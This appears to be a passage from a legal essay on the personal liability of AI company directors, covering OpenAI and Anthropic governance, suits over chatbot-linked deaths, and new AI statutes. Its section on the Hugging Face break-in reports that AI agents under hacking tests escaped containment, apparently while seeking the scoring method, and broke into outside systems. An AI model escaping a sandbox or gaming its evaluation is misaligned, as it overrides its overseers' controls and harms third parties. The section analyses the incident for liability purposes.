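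The balancing duty could change a launch decision. The smaller developer whose model might damage 1,000 hospitals would lose money by delaying its launch, but the delay would prevent expected harm worth twice that loss. If the developer were a public benefit corporation, its board would be allowed to count all of that harm and wait, and shareholders who wanted the profits would find it hard to sue.

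A board that launched would also be hard to sue. Under section 365(b), directors meet the balancing duty if they inform themselves, have no personal conflict of interest, and make a decision that someone of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board that read the safety team's memo, discussed it and voted to launch could probably pass this test. Even if it failed, the law would not normally treat the failure as disloyalty or bad faith, so an exculpation clause could protect the directors from damages.

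Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Delaware's legislature therefore required directors to consider parties like the hospital, but barred those parties from suing if directors fail to do so.

Under section 367, shareholders can sue only if together they own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. OpenAI is unlisted, so its investors would need the full 2 percent. At the $852 billion valuation that CBS News gave in May, that would be about $17 billion in shares, which very few investors could meet.

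In a listed company the hospital could buy $2 million of shares, but in a derivative suit it would have to show that it already owned shares when the directors approved the launch. The company would also receive any damages. At best, a hospital that already owned shares then might obtain an order that changed the company's future conduct.

Ordinary tort claims remain available because section 365(b) rules out only duties that arise from being a public benefit corporation. The patient who suffered brain damage could still argue in a California court that the directors took part in a tort.

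Latsonas notes that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires, and thinks the state's attorney general could in principle sue over it. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans, instead describes attorneys general as regulators of nonprofits, not public benefit corporations, in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The campaign's view fits section 367 better, because the shareholding requirement applies to any action to enforce the balance.

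Greg Curtis, who runs a nonprofit that owns shares in the clothing company Patagonia, told Latsonas that the form can become "greenwashing completely". Curtis worries that managers with several competing aims can justify almost anything. The worry is reasonable for a company constrained only by the statute, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both added their own constraints.

### OpenAI's deal with two attorneys general

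In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to give up nonprofit control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California raised the possibility of blocking the plan. OpenAI then proposed a restructuring that kept the nonprofit in control, and completed it on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit received about 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft about 27 percent. Employees and other investors hold the rest.

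The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the closest thing to a director's duty to outsiders that a frontier AI developer has accepted. Under its fifth term, the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to "the [nonprofit], the Mission, and the public beneficiaries of the [nonprofit]". This term is far more definite than the Charter because it specifies which directors owe the duty and ties the duty to Delaware law.

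The memorandum does not let the beneficiaries sue. It applies only to the attorney general and OpenAI, who agreed to take any disputes to a court in San Francisco. It sets no damages or fines, so the attorney general would probably ask for an order requiring OpenAI to keep its promises.

The terms on safety are stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. When the public benefit corporation's directors decide a safety or security question, they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" apart from the mission. They couldn't weigh the cost of a three-month delay against the danger to hospitals. But they could still argue that the revenue would pay for safety research, or that waiting would let a more careless competitor get ahead, because the mission of benefiting humanity is broad enough to support many decisions that shareholders would also like.

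The nonprofit also keeps a safety and security committee. Under the Delaware Department of Justice's version of the terms, the committee can stop a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the public benefit corporation's board, but he may attend all its meetings and receives everything the directors regularly see, along with any extra information on safety. If the directors received the safety team's memo, Kolter should receive it too.

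The nonprofit appoints all the business's directors and can remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that these shareholders could remove directors who they think take the mission too seriously.

A bigger weakness is that the two boards began with the same members, except for Kolter. The terms required that, within a year, one more director serve only on the nonprofit's board. Most of the people who supervise the business are therefore supervising themselves. OpenAI agreed to train the directors who sit on both boards every year on the duties they owe in each role, but training can't make them independent. San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports experts' fears that the for-profit company could end up in charge.

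In principle, an attorney general could sue if the committee let a dangerous model out for commercial reasons. California's is entitled to regular meetings with OpenAI, 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to change the company's mission or control, and outside experts to review such changes at the nonprofit's expense. (Attorneys general can also sue AI developers under consumer-protection law, which is a separate power.)

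The public has to rely on elected officials who also have other priorities. The memorandum's opening pages discuss jobs and tax revenue, and its first term concerns keeping OpenAI's headquarters in California. An attorney general who stopped a major release might protect hospitals in Ohio but hurt employers in their own state. But Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, described her office as "not shy to go into the courtroom", and she and her Californian counterpart have won more concessions than any donor or shareholder.

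### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, founded in 2021, is a public benefit corporation whose purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Because it was never a charity, it did not need an attorney general's approval for its structure. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

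The Trust holds a single special share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's board. The share gives the Trust no right to profits and generally no vote on other matters. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trustees have no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic says the trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders on AI's benefits and risks.

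If Anthropic's board decided to launch a model despite a worrying memo, the trustees could replace a majority of the directors, but the filing describes no power for the trustees to stop the launch themselves. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a launch, but Anthropic's trustees are more separate from the business than the directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards.

Anthropic's directors must also balance competing interests when the question is about safety. These include "the best interests of those materially affected by our conduct", according to the company's prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. This would cover the hospital, but section 365(b) would stop the hospital from suing over how the directors balanced those interests. The Trust doesn't give the hospital a claim either. It is a purpose trust, which serves an aim instead of named people. Lawyers who helped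 to design it wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce its terms, and so could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough.

When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a safeguard in case an untested arrangement went wrong. The same provision would also let shareholders weaken the Trust if it became inconvenient.

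According to Anthropic's 2026 filing for its public share offering, its seven co-founders will control a company called Founder LLC, whose single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use that share. On thezvi's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and the Trust will run Anthropic only after enough founders have left. He thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

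The filing also includes safeguards in case the Trust fails. KSL reports that if someone who does not share Anthropic's mission obtained the Class T stock, the company's directors would still have to follow its public benefit provisions. Once most of the founders have left and their special share no longer exists, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

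Anthropic's filing warns investors that the company's structure may produce decisions that conflict with its financial interests in the short, medium or long term (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). It also warns that the Trust and the founders may have different interests from other shareholders (UA.News, *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*). If Anthropic delays a model for safety and its share price falls, these warnings will make it harder for investors to argue that the company misled them. But if Anthropic releases the model and it injures someone outside the company, the warnings give that person no grounds to argue that Anthropic should have delayed it.

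### Can the promises survive commercial pressure?

In 2017 Altman told an interviewer that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole". That November, Brockman wrote in his private notes, "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and converted it to a public benefit corporation in 2025. OpenAI once reserved the most advanced AI for the nonprofit to govern, but under the new structure the nonprofit has only its safety powers and power over the board.

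Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). It did try to control the business at least once, in November 2023, when its board dismissed Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him then left the board. They had the legal power to remove him, but they couldn't run an AI company without its staff. A safety committee that halted a valuable model might face the same threat of mass resignations.

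OpenAI also dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in a tax form released in November 2025, as Ebrahim, a professor of management, noticed. The omission probably matters less than critics fear, because OpenAI's agreement with California relies on the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and has separate rules on safety. Gioino (2026) reports concern that investors with a share of the profits now sit on the board.

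The Charter is more vulnerable. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. The agreement with California requires the public benefit corporation to publish the Charter, but *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise isn't legally binding because it isn't in the company's certificate of incorporation. According to Demystify's *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed*, the new principles OpenAI issued in 2026 leave out both this promise and the fiduciary duty to humanity. Latsonas still described the 2018 Charter as current in August.

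OpenAI maintains that commercial success serves its mission. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) argued that the nonprofit would control the business and own a large part of it, giving the nonprofit more to spend on public benefits. Two law professors testified at Musk's trial that they saw no problem with the for-profit subsidiary, and one pointed to the value it had created for the nonprofit.

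This is a good answer to the accusation that OpenAI robbed a charity, since the nonprofit's stake was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. It is a weaker answer on safety, because the nonprofit is supposed to stop dangerous releases but would lose money if stopping one lowered the company's value. A 10 percent fall would cost it $13 billion. The nonprofit will also receive more shares if their price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which Not For Private Gain argues could encourage it to favour speed over caution.

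Anthropic faces similar pressure. thezvi finds that Anthropic plays down the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety in its filing, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. In the filing, the company describes a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing". Its founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, so they would personally gain less from a hasty launch, and their voting power protects them from impatient investors.

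That protection is useful if the founders want to be cautious despite market pressure. But if the founders and employees decided they needed a risky launch to keep up with competitors, the trustees might be unable to stop them, and nobody outside the company would have a right to enforce the mission.

Under OpenAI's structure, the attorneys general can represent outsiders, but they had the most bargaining power while the company still needed their consent to restructure. To stop a dangerous launch now, they would have to learn about it in time and persuade a judge that the nonprofit's directors had breached their duties.

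## What stands between people harmed by AI and the directors of its developer?

People injured by AI cannot enforce a developer's mission, so they have sued companies, and in some cases founders and chief executives, under older law on negligence, dangerous products and consumer protection. No court appears to have decided yet whether any of these individuals owes damages, so most of what claimants say about them is still allegation.

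### Who the claimants have sued

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with Google and the company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. According to Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented Garcia, Conway kept the founders in the case because of their personal involvement in the product. In January 2026 the founders, the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court will decide whether the founders were careless.

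Most later suits concern ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI and Altman that August, and other families and users followed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that a San Francisco court assigned twelve cases to one judge for pretrial proceedings in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* summarises eight of them, including five about deaths. The cases are still at an early stage, and on December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

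| Suit | Who is suing | Individuals sued | Did the injured people use the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia (2024) | A user's mother | Shazeer and De Freitas | Yes |
| ChatGPT cases in San Francisco (from 2025) | Users and families | Altman, in at least some | Mostly |
| Jane Doe (April 2026) | A woman who fears a user | Altman | No |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting (April and September 2026) | Victims and families | Altman | No |
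| Florida (June 2026) | The state | Altman | Some did |
| Texas (October 2026) | The state | Altman | Some did |

Altman also sits on OpenAI's board, but the claimants are suing him over what he did as its chief executive. None of these suits names an outside director, meaning one with no management job at the company. (Musk's suit was about a donor's money and not an injury.)

Some claimants have left room to name more defendants later. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) lists ten unidentified employees and ten unidentified investors as defendants alongside Altman. California lets claimants use such placeholders and fill in the names once they learn them, but the placeholders in this complaint don't mention directors.

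### Connecting a person to the decision

To sue an individual, a claimant has to link that person to the decision that caused the harm. The most detailed attempt so far is the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which brings nine of its ten counts, all but the fraud count, against Altman as well as OpenAI.

Some of Florida's accusations would fit almost any chief executive, such as the claim that Altman "generally controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" the company's conduct. Others are much more specific, such as the claim that he personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production. Florida also alleges that in early 2024 OpenAI learned of a coming Google release and moved the launch of its own model, GPT-4o, to the day before. According to Florida, OpenAI then tested GPT-4o for one week instead of several months, and Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who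 demanded more time.

If Florida proves this, Altman took part in the launch decision just as much as the directors who read the safety team's memo and went ahead. But the state makes all its allegations, except those about public statements, on "information and belief", and took many of them from press reports. Florida will need documents and witnesses, because a jury can't find a company or its chief executive careless based on an anonymous quotation in a magazine.

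Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in October. According to Biometric Update's *Texas sues OpenAI, Sam Altman over ChatGPT safety and age verification*, the state wants to hold Altman liable both for his "direct involvement" and for his own deceptive statements. The statements are easier to prove than the involvement, because a plaintiff can show what a chief executive told an interviewer without the minutes of a meeting. But they are less useful to a bystander, such as a hospital whose network the company's model damaged, because the bystander never relied on them.

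OpenAI responded that it had worked closely with experts to reduce risks and add safeguards, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

Participation is harder to establish when the company disputes who made the decision. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had deactivated the suspect's ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after its systems flagged it for violent content, but did not tell the police. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes 30 suits by people who were at the school, in addition to seven that victims' families filed in April. The claimants allege that investigators recommended alerting the police, that the public relations team overruled them, and that Altman and the head of that team, Chris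 Lehane, approve such decisions. OpenAI replied that neither Lehane nor public relations played any part in the original decision. Only the company's internal messages are likely to settle the dispute, and the claimants cannot demand those until the case is under way.

An outside director would be even further from such a decision. Florida's allegations about OpenAI's board might even help the directors. The state claims that in December 2022 Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of the forthcoming GPT-4 model, when the panel had not approved some of them. Under California law, directors are not careless if they reasonably rely on what a chief executive tells them.

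That defence weakens once directors have a reason to doubt the chief executive. According to Florida, the board asked for proof and discovered the missing approvals. When the board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023, it complained that he had not been candid with it. Someone hurt by GPT-4o, which came out six months later, could argue that the new directors should have checked what he told them about safety testing. The directors could answer that they had waited for a law firm to review the dismissal before declaring full confidence in him. Florida alleges that nobody wrote a report of that review, which would make it harder to show what the directors learned. The claimant would still need evidence specific to GPT-4o, such as proof that a director heard about the one-week test and did nothing.

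### People who never opened the app

Customers can argue that a developer owes care to the people who use its product, but bystanders must also explain why that duty extends to them.

In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, including a belief that she was spying on him. His estate is suing separately in federal court. OpenAI and Altman asked Judge Richard Seeborg to throw out the son's case because of the mother's, but he refused in April 2026. He reasoned that a model's role in harm to someone else is "not necessarily coextensive" with its role in a user's suicide, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling did not address whether Altman owed Adams or Soelberg a duty.

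California law is fairly generous to bystanders harmed by defective products. In 1969 the state's supreme court let people sue the manufacturer of a car that hit theirs after a fault made its driver lose control. The judges thought bystanders deserved more protection than buyers, who can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker.

The claim is harder if another person did the harm. Since a 2021 decision about sexual abuse by a taekwondo coach, California courts have asked whether the defendant helped create the danger. If it did not, it normally has no duty to protect the victim unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. Adams's estate can argue that ChatGPT made her son more dangerous. The Tumbler Ridge claimants can argue something similar, but they also argue that OpenAI should have called the police, which sounds more like a claim about failure to rescue.

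The best precedent for that part of the case is *Tarasoff*, in which the Supreme Court of California held in 1976 that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens to kill someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. But a therapist treats a limited number of patients and is trained to judge how dangerous they are, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. If it had to report every frightening conversation, it would report many harmless people to the police. The argument for a duty is much stronger where OpenAI's own investigators had singled out one account, as the claimants allege they did here.

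In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe tried another approach, negligent entrustment, for which the usual example is lending a car to someone you know is drunk. It is the first claim in Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026), which names Altman as a defendant. Doe feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI suspended his account the day before she sued, and a judge quickly ordered the company to keep it blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

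That is about as fast as a court can help anyone, and the order came before the harm Doe feared. But it dealt with the account, which the company controls. To win the entrustment claim against Altman himself, Doe would presumably have to show that he knew, or should have known, about this user.

Bystanders who lose only money face another obstacle. In 2019 the Supreme Court of California rejected claims by shops and other businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak drove residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. The businesses had suffered no injury or property damage, and the judges feared that if they allowed these claims, they would have no sensible way to limit who else could sue. If a court treats records as property, the hospital has a better claim than those businesses because the model damaged its records. The hospital's suppliers, who lost nine days of orders, probably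 have no claim.

### What could anyone have foreseen?

The chief executives of AI companies have been unusually frank about what could go wrong. Both Florida and Texas quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Florida also quotes a 2023 interview in which he worried about an AI that could "hack into computer systems", and a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes.

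These quotations will probably make an impression on a jury, but they don't show that he knew about any particular fault. TEPCO's former executives avoided liability because they had only a disputed forecast, and a remark about the end of the world is vaguer than a forecast about a stretch of coast. If such a remark were enough for liability, a founder who warned the public about AI would be easier to sue than one who kept quiet.

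In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. After publishing this, nobody at OpenAI could plausibly argue that it was unforeseeable for a user in crisis to turn to ChatGPT. But the document is also evidence that OpenAI was taking care, because it explained how more than 170 mental health experts had helped to improve the model's answers.

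The strongest warnings concern a specific person or fault. OpenAI's systems automatically flagged the Tumbler Ridge account, and people then reviewed it. But a claimant suing an outside director has to show that the warning reached the board or should have. A safety team's memo about a model that breaks into networks should reach the board, but one flagged account out of hundreds of millions normally would not.

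### How much testing is enough?

Even if a danger is foreseeable, a developer is negligent only if it took less care than it should have. A court can compare a surgeon with other surgeons, but such comparisons are less useful for frontier AI developers because they have few competitors, change their methods every few months and have often released models under pressure from one another.

In American courts, it is not a complete defence for a developer to show that it tested its model as thoroughly as everyone else did. In the best-known case, from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the forecast. Although most tugs carried no such radios, Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

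Claimants can also use the developer's own rules against it. Florida alleges that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems, and that the team responsible later admitted its testing of GPT-4o had been "squeezed". A company that breaks its own safety policy isn't automatically negligent, and it would be unfortunate if lawyers concluded that vague policies were legally safer. But if a company decided that a test was necessary when it wasn't under pressure to launch, then skipped the test to launch a day before Google, a jury could reasonably question why.

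Claimants can also borrow a standard from the criminal law. Of the eight ChatGPT cases that The Volokh Conspiracy summarises, four allege breaches of California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. A claimant who proves such a breach doesn't also have to persuade the jury that the conduct was unreasonable. But it is hard to say that a company deliberately encouraged suicide when its software produced the encouragement, and harder still to say so of a director who never saw the conversation.

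Claimants can avoid this problem by suing over a defective product, because a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the Raines are making this argument. Conway accepted a version of it in Garcia's case, treating Character.AI as a product for claims about the app's design but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed.

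Product liability helps claimants much less against individuals. It normally applies to businesses that make or sell the product, and a director does neither personally. Florida has named Altman in both of its product liability counts, but a court may well decide that the manufacturer is OpenAI, not Altman. An outside director would have an even stronger defense, so a claimant would still have to prove negligence.

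### When a user or a model does the damage

OpenAI's lawyers argued that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death in their answer to his parents' lawsuit. They said that he had considered suicide before he used the chatbot and had evaded its safeguards in breach of the terms of use, and that it had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. His parents allege that ChatGPT also discouraged him from confiding in people who might have stopped him, and helped him plan his death.

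Courts used to treat suicide and crime as breaking the link between an earlier careless act and the harm. They are now more willing to ask whether the risk of the later act is what made the earlier one careless. In 1975 the Supreme Court of California upheld a verdict against a radio station that had offered a prize to the first listener to find a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to catch the disc jockey forced another motorist off the road, and the motorist died. The station was liable because it should have expected teenagers to race, even though they were the ones driving and the motorist was not taking part in the contest.

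The reasoning suits Adams's estate well, if it can show that encouraging a paranoid man's delusions made violence likely. It suits the Tumbler Ridge claimants less well, unless ChatGPT encouraged the attack. They also accuse OpenAI and Altman of aiding and abetting the shooting, and here a more recent precedent is against them. In 2023 the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that Twitter had aided an Islamic State attack by failing to remove the group's supporters from its platform. The judges wanted something closer to knowing help with the attack itself. (That case was about a federal terrorism statute, but the court drew on the general law of aiding and abetting.)

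Another problem is that directors might argue they could not have caused something a model did by itself. Neither the haulage firm nor the developer, for example, wanted the firm's model to break into the hospital's network. Since January 2026, a California statute has prevented anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a claim on the ground that the AI acted autonomously. Defendants may still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it.

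The statute may not cover directors, who usually haven't developed or used the model themselves, but a claim against them shouldn't need it to succeed. A model isn't a legal person, so directors shouldn't be able to defend themselves by arguing that it made its own decision, just as a dog's owner can't when the dog escapes through a broken fence. Liability should depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable and who knew they were defective.

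### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment protects a lot of speech that has terrible results. In 1988 a California appeals court rejected a suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne and his record company by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself after listening to Osbourne's songs. If a chatbot's answers have the same protection as song lyrics, many of the ChatGPT cases could fail however carelessly the company acted.

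Character Technologies made this argument in Garcia's case. Conway replied that she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The case then settled, so no appeal court will decide the question there. There are good reasons to treat chatbots differently from songs. Osbourne recorded the same words for everyone, while a chatbot responds to what one person has just confided and can continue the conversation for months. But people have a right to receive information as well as to express it, and a rule that made developers liable for every dangerous answer would probably also stop chatbots from discussing suicide with people who need help.

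Developers may also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which an online service is not liable as the publisher of information that someone else provided. The law protects individuals too, and in 2014 an appeals court applied it to Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, as well as to the company. But OpenAI's own model writes ChatGPT's replies, so they may not count as information that someone else provided. At a 2023 hearing Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law might not protect AI-generated content. Character Technologies did not use the defence when it asked Conway to dismiss the case.

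Neither defence would protect the directors whose model shut the operating theatres much. Breaking into a hospital's network and corrupting its records isn't expressing an opinion, and the claimants wouldn't be suing the directors as publishers. Claims over what AI agents do may therefore get past this stage more easily than claims over what chatbots write.

### Finding the right court

Florida sued Altman in Highlands County, more than 2,000 miles from his office. It alleges that the court has jurisdiction over him because he personally took part in conduct that affected Floridians. Personal involvement matters because Florida's courts generally have no jurisdiction over an executive from another state who acted only on the company's behalf. In 1993 the state's supreme court applied that rule to the chief executive of the company behind 7-Eleven, who had been sued over an assault at one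 of its shops. The rule has exceptions for fraud and other deliberate wrongs, but the fraud count is the only one that doesn't name Altman.

Californian claimants can sue Altman in California, but an outside director may live in New York or London. Delaware law partly solves this problem. Anyone who joins the board of a Delaware company accepts that the state's courts may hear certain cases against them. In 2016, Delaware's supreme court held that these include claims by outsiders if the company is also a defendant and the director is a proper party. A hospital could therefore sue OpenAI and all its directors together in Delaware.

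A court that has jurisdiction over a foreign claimant's case may still be reluctant to hear it. On the day the new Tumbler Ridge suits were filed, OpenAI asked the San Francisco court to dismiss the first seven, arguing that British Columbia was a better place to hear them. The victims, the police and most of the witnesses to the shooting are there, but the people who decided what to do about the account are in California, as are their messages. If the cases move, the claimants may have to start again under Canadian law and could find it harder to pursue Altman. The father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died after using ChatGPT, is also suing in San Francisco and could face a similar request.

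### Getting paid

Families have at least two reasons to sue Altman even though OpenAI can afford to pay a great many of them. A chief executive who has to answer questions under oath, and whose name appears in headlines, may want to settle sooner. The company also might not always be able to pay.

California's rules on sharing damages strengthen the second reason. Everyone at fault is liable for all of the financial loss, but only for their own share of the award for suffering. Suppose the patient who suffered brain damage needs $10 million for care, and a jury awards another $5 million for suffering. The jury finds one director 5 percent to blame, and the developer has gone bankrupt. The director would owe the whole $10 million for care and $250,000 for suffering, a total of $10.25 million out of $15 million.

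Insurance may not cover directors' liability to people harmed by AI. Directors' liability policies usually exclude claims for injury and physical damage, because companies are supposed to insure those under their general liability policies. These general policies often cover directors too, but in January 2026 the organisation that drafts standard policies for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If a company has accepted such an exclusion, its directors could be covered by neither policy. An injured patient might receive nothing from the $300 million policy that was meant to help pay 1,000 hospitals.

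When a state sues, much of the money goes to the state. Florida and Texas are both seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. If a court counted each of a million Floridian users as one violation, the maximum would be $10 billion, though judges rarely award close to that much. Florida is also seeking damages and restitution. The restitution could go to people who paid for ChatGPT, but it would do little for someone injured by another person's use of ChatGPT.

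### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part and that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI did not discover the break-in until days later, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which four nonprofit groups filed in November.

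No customer had asked the agents to break in, and no user had misled them. That removes several of the obstacles above and makes the break-in a good test of California's rule, which makes directors liable if they took part in the harmful conduct or carelessly failed to address a known hazard.

A director's participation would be hard to prove because boards don't normally approve individual tests. The claimant would need something like an email in which a director approved the test, agreed to run it with weaker safeguards, or refused to pay for better isolation. An executive who supervised the research would be a more promising defendant than an outside director.

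The second route looks better. The board controlled the hazard, since it could have told managers to stop the tests until they were safe. It also knew, or could easily have found out, that the agents were dangerous, because the test was meant to measure that danger. But the claimant would also have to show that the directors knew, or had reason to know, that the agents might get out. Incident logs, earlier test reports and the minutes of the board's safety committee should show whether this had happened before on a smaller scale, and whether staff had asked for stronger isolation and anyone had told the board or the committee. They should also show who was supposed to be watching the agents and whether a director ever asked. Without that evidence, the claimant would have only the directors' general responsibility for safety, which is not enough.

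The directors would probably win if nobody had warned them and competent engineers had assured them that the agents were isolated. They could also argue that courts should not discourage testing, because it is how a developer learns what its models can do. This is true, but a developer should still contain the agents it tests, just as a laboratory that does useful research on dangerous viruses is expected to contain the viruses.

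Even if the board minutes contained clear evidence against the directors, Hugging Face would still face the problem that California has mostly limited this kind of personal liability to physical injury. Its losses were presumably the cost of investigating and repairing the damage. The nonprofits allege that another agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. If an agent had altered a prescription there and a patient had died as a result, the patient's family would have a claim based on physical injury, assuming a Californian court would hear it.

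OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot", and the nonprofits allege that several developers have since been investigating thousands of similar events. After the next such event, the directors of every frontier developer will find it very difficult to say that they had no reason to ask about isolation. They will resemble the sawmill president, whose manager had told him that the line had fallen before.

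### Suing the company alone

So far the break-in has led to suits against companies. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Eight other states had already mentioned the break-in in October suits against OpenAI that were mostly about the safety of ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that Iowa included a separate claim about the company's testing of autonomous agents. If California wins, its judgment will not normally bind directors who were not parties to the case, so anyone who later sued them would have to prove the facts again.

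The nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on November 12 but named no individuals as defendants. They want an injunction, and AP's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) describes their aim as freezing the companies' models. One of their lawyers is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. When Platkin sued OpenAI on behalf of a woman who says ChatGPT harmed her mental health, he did name Altman, according to NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*.

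The difference makes sense because an injured person wants money and has a reason to sue everyone who might owe it, while someone who wants to stop a release needs only an order against the company. Adding the directors to that second kind of case would give the other side more lawyers and more grounds for delay.

American courts treat an order against a company as binding on the people in charge once they know about it, so a director who deliberately has the company disobey can be fined or jailed for contempt. Texas is asking for an order of this kind against OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*, the company would have to get approval from an independent evaluator before releasing any new model to Texans. If a court granted the order and the directors knowingly released a model without that approval, a judge would only have to decide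 whether they had obeyed the order, not whether they owed a duty of care to the hospital or whether testing for another three months was reasonable.

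## Would a new statutory duty on AI directors work?

A legislature that wanted AI directors to answer for the harm their companies do could write the duty into a statute instead of waiting for a test case. California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws on advanced AI, but those laws impose the new duties on companies rather than directors.

### What the new laws require

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's summary, *California SB 53* (2025). They must also assess those risks and publish reports on their models. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* explains that the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation and that whistleblowers inside a company can sue it for retaliation.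 An engineer whom the developer punished for writing the safety memo might therefore have a claim under SB 53, but the hospital would not.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The state can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Act gives injured people no new right to sue, but it preserves any claims they have under other laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the current version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

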